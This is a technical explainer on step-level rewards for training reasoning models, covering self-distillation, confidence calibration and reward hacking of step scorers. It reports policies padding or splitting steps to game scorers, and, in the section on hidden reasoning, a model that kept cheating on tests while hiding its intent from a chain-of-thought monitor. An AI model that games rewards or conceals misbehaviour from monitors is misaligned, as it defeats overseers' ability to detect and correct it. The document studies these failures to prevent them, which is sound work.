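Imitation made the model much worse, probably because a 7B model can copy the surface of R1's long reasoning without being able to do the reasoning. Outcome rewards barely changed its score. Rewarding similarity to the whole solution added 1.3 points to the untrained model's score, and scoring each step separately added 3.0, so dividing the solution into steps seems to have helped. But a method that rewards only the final answer also added 2.0 points. It starts the policy near the end of the expert's solution, where a correct finish is easy, then moves the starting point back.

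These differences are small for the benchmarks used. Each average combines seven scores, because Deng and colleagues tested the three competition sets twice, once with a single answer per problem and once with 32 sampled answers. They report an average of 27.6 for SRL, but its seven printed scores average 26.9. The other averages in the table match their scores. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so SRL's lead over outcome rewards on AIME25 with single answers (13.3% compared with 10.0%) is one problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that two runs of the same model on such a benchmark can differ by up to 15 points. It also reports that even random rewards can raise Qwen models' scores, an effect that other researchers didn't find with Llama or OLMo. Deng and colleagues trained only Qwen models.

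The averages over 32 answers are steadier, and they favour SRL less:

| | Outcome rewards | SRL |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| AIME24 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| AIME25 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

SRL also did better on Minerva Math, with 36.4% compared with 33.8%, though that comes from single answers.

The gain also depends on filtering out prompts on which all the attempts score about the same. When Deng and colleagues kept those prompts, SRL's average fell to 24.7, no better than the untrained model's. This may be because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences in wording into large advantages. The outcome-reward model had its own filter, so the main comparison is fair in this respect, but a designer who used the step reward without filtering should expect little benefit.

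The difference was larger for software. Deng and colleagues trained a 7B coding model on single commands from Claude's programming sessions and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. Given the files that needed changing, it fixed 14.8% of the issues, compared with 5.8% for the same model before training and 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, which learned by imitation from the same starting point. When the models had to find the files themselves, the figures were 8.6%, 3.2% and 4.2%. However, SWE-Gym-7B learned from a different set of sessions, so better data could explain some of SRL's lead. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability in February 2026, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" that September in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The benchmark's flaws probably hurt all three models alike, so their ranking may still be informative, but these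 are small models that failed most of the tasks.

The experiment supports the modest claim that a small model can learn something from filtered step scores on problems where it learns nothing from outcome rewards. It is weaker evidence that step scores are better than other ways of using an expert's solution.

### Practising on someone else's work

SRL always trains the policy to continue from the expert's steps, so the policy gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* calls this exposure bias. It can be worse for an agent, because a bad command changes the files or accounts that all its later commands use. Training with outcome rewards after SRL makes the policy write whole solutions itself, which may be one reason the combination scored highest.

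Another remedy might be to teach the model what good repairs look like. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, took failed attempts, had GPT-5.6 Sol mark an error in each, and asked a copy of the model that could see the reference solution to continue correctly from that point. They then trained the model to imitate these corrections without showing it the solution. It became better at predicting corrections to problems it hadn't seen. But when it continued from an error by itself, it reached the right answer less often than a model trained without the corrections. This was a small pilot, with 25 held-out problems for one model and 20 for another, and the untrained models already solved about nine in ten of them. The result is still a reason to test both whether a model can recognise a good repair and whether it can make one.

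Exposure bias disappears if the policy writes its own attempts and a teacher corrects them. But the teacher may be using information the policy doesn't have, which is a separate problem.

Suppose a key is in one of two closed, labeled drawers, and the teacher knows which one and opens it immediately. A student that imitates the teacher without this knowledge can only learn to open each drawer about half the time. It never learns to read the labels first, because the teacher never needed to. *One Symptom, Three Levers* traces the term for this problem, the imitation gap, to Weihs and colleagues, who proved that a student can end up with a poor policy in this way even when the teacher always acts correctly. The paper contrasts this with a driving system whose teacher saw an exact map of the scene while the student had only a camera. Imitation worked there because the camera image contained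 what the student needed.

The same thing can happen with facts. A teacher that has the archive record of the small-town bridge will write "It opened in 1934" without searching or hedging, and it is right to do so. A student that imitates the teacher without having the record learns to state a year just as directly, without the evidence for it.

### A target for every token

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees the reference solution $s$. The student writes an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$. At each position in the attempt, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and the student learns to match them. The loss is

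$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ the attempt so far. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they agree. Some versions reverse the order of the two distributions or cap the contribution of any one token.

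Suppose that at some point the student would write "Wait" with probability 0.30 and "So" with probability 0.70. The teacher can see that the attempt is on course, so its probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence is

$$0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.30} + 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.70} \approx 0.28$$

and an update to reduce it makes "Wait" less likely. The student can't see what made the pause unnecessary, so it may learn to pause less everywhere, including where it should. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes this as a general pattern. Conditioning on the solution raises the probability of tokens the solution already implies and lowers that of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model that knows the answer doesn't need.

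The method is attractive because it provides a target at every token of the student's own attempts, without a larger model. But the target depends only on what the teacher would write next. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VASPO* that a token the teacher prefers may lead to a continuation that the student can't complete alone.

The results can be especially bad for agents. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* gives an example from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that a model operates by writing code. With a short instruction in its prompt, the model fetched a user's music recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one, all in two turns. After distillation, without the instruction, it again took two turns and finished with the same call. But it looked up playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before it had computed anything,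 and submitted a variable it had never assigned a value.

Averaged over eight measures of success on AppWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 12.3 before training, 25.6 after training with outcome rewards, and 5.3 after distillation. Distillation lowered Gemma4-E4B's score from 13.0 to 0.6. The instructions were useful, so the study tried using them another way. When most of the model's attempts at a task failed, the model tried again with the instruction in its prompt, and the study used ordinary outcome rewards to choose which of these attempts to reinforce. No part of the loss trained the model to act as if it had the instruction when it didn't. This method raised the two models' scores to 27.4 and 32.5.

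The improvement lasted after the instruction was removed, apparently because the instruction determined so little of each successful attempt. In 78% of these attempts, only one turn accounted for a fifth or more of the instruction's total effect. The model could have chosen most of the other turns from what it could see without the instruction, and training reinforced those turns too.

### Learning not to hesitate

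In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's expressions of doubt depend on the information it is given. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time, and counted how often its answers used ten words, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

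| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A short solution, without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop in doubt words comes from shorter answers. Doubt words fell from 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens, which is a large change but much smaller than the twentyfold drop in the raw counts.

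A model can reasonably express less doubt when it has the solution in view. To test what happens when it learns to write that way without the solution, Kim and colleagues trained the same model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution in view. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME24, and from 92.2% to 65.5% on the easier MATH500. Training on 800 correct answers that it had written unaided changed the scores only slightly, to 51.0% and 90.9%. Every answer in both sets was correct, so an outcome check couldn't have identified the harmful set. The answers written with the solution in view were also shorter, at about 2,000 tokens each compared with about 12,000, so this comparison doesn't show whether the drop in accuracy came from their length or from their lack of doubt.

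*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of expressing doubt by training four models on their own reasoning, generated without expressions of uncertainty. All four got worse on AIME24. The largest relative drop was from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from five problems to one. The reasoning model in the group fell from 50% to 30% and became less likely to correct itself unprompted.

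On-policy self-distillation can have a similar effect, although the student learns from its own attempts. When Kim and colleagues gave the teacher, but not the student, full solutions, AIME24 accuracy fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the short solution. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that the more the teacher saw, the fewer points a reasoning (or "thinking") model had in its work where it might change direction. Models that answer directly hardly changed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites that paper for relative losses of up to 17% on thinking models.

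In chemistry, however, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that a confident style does little harm when the training problems cover a narrow range of tasks and the test problems resemble them. They suggest it does more harm when the model meets unfamiliar problems and has to notice that its first idea is wrong. If they are right, the damage would be hard to detect during training, because a designer who tests only on familiar problems may see the scores rise.

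### What the solution contributes

When self-distillation improves a model, the obvious explanation is that the student learned from the solution. Several audits from 2026 tested this by withholding the solution from the teacher.

In the most common set-up, the teacher has its thinking mode switched on and the student answers directly, so the two differ even when both see only the problem. Qiu and Agarwal trained some Qwen3 students with teachers that saw only the problem and others with teachers that also saw the solution. After 100 updates, the students whose teachers saw only the problem were ahead by 1.4 points for the 1.7B model, 15.2 for the 4B and 8.6 for the 8B, although the first difference could be chance. They call this "reasoning arbitrage" and suspect that the student is learning to use abilities in its direct mode that the model already had in its thinking mode.

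Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the solution was not a hint. For Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 28.5% to 45.0% when the teacher saw the right solution, and to 55.8% when it saw the unrelated one. The difference in thinking modes can't explain this, because teacher and student both answered directly. When the teacher saw only the correct final answer, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 18.7%, so the answer was not enough by itself. Perhaps a worked solution to any mathematics problem makes the teacher respond in a more careful style, which the student then picks up.

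*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* reports the smallest differences. On problems like those in training, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to another problem, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six kinds of reference compared.

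The study also complicates the idea that training does harm by making the student express less doubt. Teachers with a reference made words such as "wait" and "check" less likely both when the student answered directly, where training helped, and when it thought at length, where training did harm. Reducing the training pressure on those words barely changed how often the student used them. At least for this small model, the loss of those words may be more a symptom of the damage than its cause.

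A teacher may also make poor use of a solution. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 12 attempts, Qiu and Agarwal found that a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt was right 58.6% of the time, compared with 0% without it. But when they showed the teachers partial attempts that contained an error and asked whether the work was correct so far, teachers of all three sizes caught only 13% to 25.5% of the errors. Copying the solution would explain some of this gap, and the answer closely reproduced the solution in a third of the improvements they confirmed on the hard problems. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a judge that can produce the right answer with the reference in view can also find a mistake.

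Reference solutions may still be useful. Qiu and Agarwal also tested a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model. Student and teacher were both in thinking mode, so a teacher without the solution would have been identical to the student and provided no training signal. The variant ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while standard self-distillation ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below them.

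Wu and colleagues gave the solution to PPO's critic, the network that predicts rewards, so it could better estimate whether the student would succeed on its own from a given point. The teacher's preferences only adjusted the size of some updates. This improved average accuracy over ordinary PPO by 2.6 points for one model and 1.8 for another, while self-distillation alone made both worse. The solution helps measure what the student can do, and the student doesn't have to write as if it had read the solution.

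Judging whether such training worked requires comparing the model with one trained the same way but without reference solutions, not just with the untrained model. The comparison should cover unfamiliar problems and each mode that people will use.

### Confidence without the knowledge behind it

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model solved 30% of the problems alone and 98% with the full solution. If it had stated 98% confidence while it could see the solution, it would have been about right. If it learned to repeat that statement without the solution, it would claim 98% confidence while solving only 30% of the problems. A statement of confidence may become wrong when one model copies it from another, even though a correct answer stays correct, because the statement is partly about what the speaker knows.

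Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, describe this formally. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly by itself, and $\mu_T(x, z)$ the teacher's chance when it also sees privileged information $z$. If $z$ helps on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_T(x, z) - \mu(x)\big] > 0$$

so a student that copies even a perfectly calibrated teacher will overstate its confidence. More training can't remove the error, because the student is matching the wrong number.

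Zhang and colleagues had models write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. On science questions, Qwen3-8B began with a mean stated confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 31%. After self-distillation from expert demonstrations, its confidence was 0.97 and its accuracy 49%. Stated confidence was already far too high, and it rose further for both models on both tasks. But accuracy rose by more, so the gap narrowed each time. These figures don't quite support the paper's description of distillation as making overconfidence worse. They do show that a model can become much more accurate and still report near certainty when about half its answers are wrong.

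Their remedy is to teach the student the teacher's reasoning, but with a confidence based on the student's own success rate. The student attempts each question several times without help, and a program counts how often it is right. If it succeeds in three of eight attempts, the trainers replace the stated confidence with 0.375, both in the text the student learns from and in what the teacher sees. For Qwen3-8B, this brought mean confidence to within 12 points of accuracy in every test. OLMo-3-7B improved too, but remained up to 23 points overconfident.

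Step scores can teach false certainty even without distillation. Suppose the expert's step is "It opened in 1934." and the policy writes "I think it opened in 1934." The text-matching score used in SRL gives this 0.82, because the extra words match nothing in the reference. The confident error "It opened in 1937." scores 0.94. SRL doesn't score the policy's private reasoning, so the policy could still express doubt there, but the reader would see only the confident sentence. A judge could ignore the added "I think", or even reward it, but scoring it properly would require information about how sure the policy was, which the reference solution doesn't contain.

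Counting successes over repeated attempts provides some evidence of what a model has learned, as long as a program can tell which attempts were right. For open questions without such a check, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how consistent the answers are. But a model that has learned a false date from its training text may give that date every time.

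## Preventing and detecting reward hacking of step scores

A step score is useful only while better work scores higher. A policy can learn to score higher without doing better work, even if it has no intention of gaming the scorer. If one attempt in sixteen scores higher because it exploits a quirk in the scorer, the update makes that behaviour more likely, and after thousands of updates it may appear in every answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) attributes this to compression. A scorer reduces everything the designer cares about to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

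### Ways to collect the score

Step-reward models can give high scores to steps that only look right. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5B model using only the product of a learned step-reward model's scores across each solution. On a problem about nested circles and squares, a policy trained this way wrote a long, tidy solution in numbered steps, beginning with a restatement of the shapes. The step-reward model scored it highly, but the answer was wrong. The 1.5B model averaged 10.0% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8% after training on outcome rewards. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues found that deliberate attacks can also make such models score unsound reasoning highly.

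A policy can also gain reward by writing more steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, told a policy to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and rewarded all the text before the first incorrect step. The policy learned to write far more steps. A long step that ends in a mistake gets no reward, but if the policy splits the same text into five short steps, the first four may be rewarded.

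When the scorer compares texts, a policy can raise its score by imitating the reference's wording, even without seeing the answer. Solutions by one author tend to share phrases and layout, and in SRL the policy can pick up the style from the expert's earlier steps, which are in the prompt. Imitation is less likely to work on a judge, but the SPARE judge did accept a wrong count because the wording included the same "four choices" as the reference.

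Finally, the method may be wrong even when every step is true. A policy could solve $2x + 3 = 7$ by trying $x = 1$, which gives 5, and then $x = 2$, which gives 7. The answer is right, and a scorer that looks for false statements won't find any. But on $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, a policy that guesses this way stops at $x = 2$ and misses $x = 3$.

### Sums, means and minimums

How much a model gains by padding its solution with trivial steps depends on how the trainer combines the step scores. Suppose one attempt has ten trivial steps that score 0.9 each, and another has four sound steps that score 1.0 each.

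| Combined by | Ten trivial steps | Four sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded attempt first by a wide margin, because each extra step adds to the total. The mean and the minimum both rank the sound attempt first.

A policy can also exploit the mean by padding, which dilutes mistakes. An attempt with three sound steps and one wrong one, scored 1, 1, 1 and 0, has a mean of 0.75. If the policy adds sixteen trivial but true steps, each scored 1, without fixing the mistake, the mean rises to 0.95.

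Adding good steps can't raise the minimum, since the worst step sets the score. But this makes the minimum very sensitive to the scorer's errors. If the scorer wrongly fails 5% of valid steps, independently of one another, a sound four-step solution passes 81% of the time and a sound twenty-step solution only 36%. This rewards the policy for writing fewer steps, even when the problem needs twenty. The minimum also treats an attempt with one mistake like an attempt with six, so it gives little guidance on hard problems.

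Neither the mean nor the minimum of the step scores distinguishes a complete solution from an empty one. If a policy writes "Let $x$ be the unknown" and stops, both are 1.0. A separate check, most obviously of the final answer, has to establish that the work is finished. Another way to remove the incentive to pad is to fix in advance what can earn credit, as EG-GRPO does by rewarding only the first discovery of each listed fact.

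### Rewarding progress

Padding pays under a sum because a step earns credit for existing. A reward for progress would give it nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best. Let the state $s$ be the problem together with everything the policy has written so far, and let a function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, express how promising that state is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ earns

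$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of every finished attempt to zero, the extra reward for an attempt totals $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total depends only on the problem, so it is the same for every attempt at that problem and doesn't change which policy is best.

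Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and an attempt's potential starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6, stays there, rises to 0.8 and drops to 0 when the attempt ends. The steps earn +0.3, 0, +0.2 and −0.8, which add up to −0.3. The second step was padding and earned nothing.

Because the extra rewards always add up to the same total, they have no effect when the algorithm gives each attempt a single score. GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant. The extra rewards help when the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it. From step $t$ onwards, they add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the policy learns from the difference between the outcome and $\Phi(s_t)$. If $\Phi$ is the chance of success, reaching the right answer from a state where success was unlikely earns more credit than reaching it from one where success was likely.

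Choosing the potential is difficult, because nobody knows the true chance of success from a half-written solution. *GRPO-VPS* describes a method that probes the model's belief in the correct answer at points along its reasoning, which is the sort of quantity that could serve. A poor potential slows learning, but in theory it can't make a wrong answer more attractive than a right one. (The theorem concerns total reward. It doesn't cover further changes that a training algorithm may make to the step scores, such as dividing them by their standard deviation.)

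Similarity to a reference step doesn't have this form. If it did, every attempt at a problem would earn the same total. For $2x + 3 = 7$, the expert's steps "2x = 4" and "x = 2" score 1 each, for a total of 2. The equally valid "x + 1.5 = 3.5" followed by "x = 2" scores 0.42 and 1, for a total of 1.42, and no choice of $\Phi$ can produce both totals.

The difference matters more as solutions get longer. On a ten-step problem, an attempt that copies the expert's wording but gets the last digit of the answer wrong might total 9.8. A correct attempt that uses a different method and scores 0.5 a step would total 5, or 6 with an outcome reward of 1. SRL limits this problem by having the policy write only one step at a time, continuing from the expert's previous steps. The policy therefore can't gain by writing more steps, and extra words within a step lower its score.

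### What DeepSeek gave up on

In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek gave three reasons for leaving learned step rewards out of its training. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because labels from models were not good enough and people can't label at the necessary scale. Third, reward hacking forces trainers to keep retraining the scorer, which takes more compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still found step-reward models useful for ranking finished attempts.

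Later results largely support the third point. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested a reward that blends the average step score with the outcome, and it did worse than outcome rewards alone for all three models they trained. In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that too few step labels make the scores noisy, and report that many reward models become unreliable when the difficulty, subject or format changes. The format of a policy's output changes on its own during training.

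Most of the remedies since then leave the step scorer with less to decide.

### Step scores as a fallback

VeriGate uses scores from a step-reward model only when every attempt at a problem fails, because outcome rewards then provide no training signal. The policy attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. If some are right and some wrong, VeriGate trains with ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores. It also ignores them if all the answers are right. Before training, the 1.5B model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems and on 82.9% of a harder set.

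In those failed groups, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same attempt. Agrawal and colleagues then subtract the group's average sum from each sum and divide by the standard deviation of the group's sums. The table gives the average score of the 1.5B model on the six benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Outcome rewards (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6 |
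| Product of step scores on every problem | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only where all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate made the largest difference. When the reward was a simple product of step scores, adding the gate raised the benchmark score from 10.0 to 26.7. VeriGate's finer step credit added about one more point. VeriGate's advantage over outcome rewards was modest, at 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores. For a 7B model, the advantage over GRPO was 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains, which small benchmarks with low scores can dominate. The 7B model's reported gain of 49.93% on AIME 2024 is a rise from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem out of thirty.

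The gate doesn't remove the incentive to pad, because VeriGate still adds all later scores to each step's own score. Suppose a group contains only the two attempts from the padding example, and both fail. The ten trivial steps have sums of 9.0, 8.1 and so on down to 0.9, and the four better steps have sums of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average of all fourteen sums is 4.25, so every step of the better attempt gets a negative advantage and the first six trivial steps get a positive one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum doesn't change the advantages. But a habit that raises each step's own score by 0.1 raises the sums more in a longer attempt, so the proof doesn't cover it.

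The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* reverses this order by subtracting the average score before summing. The average in this example is 0.93, so each trivial step at 0.9 now lowers the padded attempt's total. This discourages padding only when trivial steps score below average. They may well score above it, since a step that claims almost nothing is unlikely to be wrong.

Another option is to use step scores to select training examples but leave them out of the reward. *Beyond Correctness* keeps the correct attempts with higher average step scores and the incorrect attempts with lower ones, and balances the two groups. It reports accuracy more than 4% better than blending the step and outcome rewards. With this method, a high step score can't make an incorrect attempt count as a good example, though it can still determine which correct attempts the policy learns from.

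### Penalties from the first error onwards

Liu, Yu and colleagues use the step-reward model for a narrower task, finding the first mistake in a solution. Whether a step is the first mistake has a clear meaning, unlike a score of 0.7, and ProcessBench already tests for it. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first mistake. They chose this threshold because it worked best on ProcessBench.

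A correct attempt scores 1. In a wrong attempt, the text before the first error scores 0.5 and the rest scores 0. Suppose one of four attempts is correct, and each of the others makes its first error in the fifth of ten equally long steps. Each wrong attempt averages 0.2 over its length, so the group's mean is $(1 + 3 \times 0.2)/4 = 0.4$. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.6, the steps before the error in the wrong attempts get +0.1, and everything from the error onwards gets −0.4. Outcome rewards would have penalised the steps before the error as much as the error itself.

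If three of the four attempts are right, the mean rises to 0.8, and the sound steps in the failed attempt get an advantage of −0.3. For a more capable model, Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore keep the advantage of sound steps from falling below zero.

In a sample of 3,000 wrong attempts, 88% contained at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the attempt on average. These openings may be worth keeping. On 8 of 30 competition problems where 32 attempts had all failed, the model found a right answer when it continued from one of its correct openings. However, it had 32 tries from each opening, or up to about a thousand per problem, and a thousand fresh attempts might also have solved some of these problems.

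In the first version of this method, the policy split its steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from a stretch of text just before the error, equal in length to the question. The small steps that the policy adds just before a mistake then mostly earn nothing. With this change, VPPO averaged 35.4% on eight benchmarks, compared with 33.7% for GRPO, and beat GRPO by 1.4 and 1.9 points for two other models. The scores are averages over 16 attempts per problem. Each training update took about 1.1 times as long. But the policy still decides where its steps begin, and the length of the question is an arbitrary cut-off, as Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

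### Checking the steps with a program

The most direct remedy is to replace the learned scorer. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou) argues that neural judges of reasoning steps are opaque, biased and open to hacking, and proposes rewards for steps that can be verified. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries this with chess, where a strong engine can check almost anything a player might say about a position.

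The models first learned to imitate 10,000 examples of analysis in a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, the analysis includes whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and the chance of winning. A program extracts these claims by their position in the text and compares them with the engine's analysis. Claims about captures are scored as right or wrong. Numerical claims get full credit within a tolerance and less as the error grows.

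The reward for reasoning is a weighted average of the scores for each kind of claim, with more weight on the kinds the model still gets wrong. Because the weights add up to 1 and the kinds of claim are fixed, writing more lines doesn't raise the maximum. The model also earns a reward for the quality of its chosen move. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Best move found | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chosen move matches its own analysis |
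|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome and checked claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

Outcome rewards made the model much better at choosing moves but worse at describing the position. It also began to repeat itself, and the number of different candidate moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65. A second model, built on Llama, ended up contradicting its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Using checked claims reduced this to 1.5%.

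The same thing happened on a smaller scale with GSM8K. With outcome rewards after imitation, a 0.6B model answered 76.0% of the problems correctly, but only 65.8% of its arithmetic statements were true. With checked claims, the figures were 76.3% and 90.5%.

The checks did little to improve the answers in either domain, but they made the written reasoning more accurate, which matters if someone is going to read it. This improvement is partly to be expected, since the model trained on most of the measures. Three language models that judged the chess analysis separately also preferred it, giving it an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for an equally accurate model trained only on outcomes. However, the outcome-trained model had never learned the fixed format, which may explain some of its lower marks for clarity.

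A program like this needs the true value of every claim it checks. Chess engines and arithmetic provide these values, but for most other subjects the designer has to go back to using a judge.

### Why designers leave hidden reasoning unscored

A reasoning model's private chain of thought looks like the natural place for step scores, but there is a strong argument against using it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by tricking the tests, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to do this, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch it. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the second model flagged the reasoning. With enough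 training, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

The model could avoid the penalty by cheating less or by saying less about cheating, and the second may be easier to learn. In either case, the monitor flags less cheating. A designer who scores hidden reasoning therefore risks losing one of the best ways to detect reward hacking. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it introduced its o1 model in September 2024. It did not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, because it wanted the reasoning to remain a readable record of what the model was doing.

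Outcome rewards don't entirely avoid this problem, because GRPO applies the advantage to every token, including the hidden reasoning tokens, so training changes the reasoning along with the answer. But the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, so making the reasoning look innocent doesn't raise the reward.

The chess experiment by Kim, Wang and colleagues conflicts with this advice because it scores claims inside the section marked as thinking. An error in a win rate is less worrying than a plan to cheat, and the aim was to make the reasoning more accurate. Still, 97.8% agreement between the trace and the final move doesn't establish that the analysis led to the move, because the model may only have learned to write consistent traces. A designer can avoid the conflict by asking for a worked solution in the visible answer, scoring its steps, and leaving the private section unscored,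 as SRL does.

### Signs of hacking during training

The clearest sign of reward hacking is that the step reward keeps rising while accuracy on held-out problems stalls or falls. A program should check the answers to those problems, so that measured accuracy doesn't depend on the step scorer. The held-out set also has to be large. With 500 problems and accuracy around 50%, chance alone moves measured accuracy by about two percentage points either way, which is as large as many of the gains in this field.

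Agrawal and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained on the product of step scores. The step reward rose quickly while accuracy stayed nearly flat. But they measured accuracy on problems chosen for difficulty, where it was also nearly flat for the methods that weren't hacking. Flat accuracy on very hard problems is therefore weak evidence of hacking, and a designer should also include some problems that the policy solves about half the time.

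A second scorer can help detect reward hacking that accuracy doesn't reveal. After training, Agrawal and colleagues scored both policies with the step-reward model used in training and with another one, Math-Shepherd.

| Training | Score from the training scorer | Score from Math-Shepherd | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

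The first policy had learned to produce steps that one particular scorer rates highly. The second policy did about equally well with both scorers but solved no more problems, so it isn't certain that its reasoning was better. Two scorers may also miss the same errors, especially if they were trained on similar data.

Other changes are easy to record. The number of steps per answer rose when Liu, Yu and colleagues' policy began to split its steps. The share of wrong answers with high step scores rises when a policy learns to write steps that only look right. A growing mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer, as in the chess models, suggests that the policy no longer relies on its written reasoning. None of these changes proves hacking, since a policy may, for example, need more steps for harder problems. But each is a reason to read some of the highest-scoring attempts.

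Testing the scorer before training isn't enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark may not reflect how well it works in reinforcement learning. The benchmark contains ordinary mistakes, whereas training pushes the policy toward the mistakes this scorer misses.

### Right answers by wrong methods

Held-out accuracy can't reveal a policy that reaches right answers by shortcuts. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to measure how common such shortcuts are in finished models. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three language models judged whether each solution replaced the essential step with guessing, searching or a recalled formula. The judges didn't see the correct answer, and no model judged its own work.

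The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Among answers that had counted as correct, the panel flagged 44.1% of GPT-4.1's, an older model included as a weak comparison, but only 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. The figure was about 21% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Before proposing an answer and checking it, one model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

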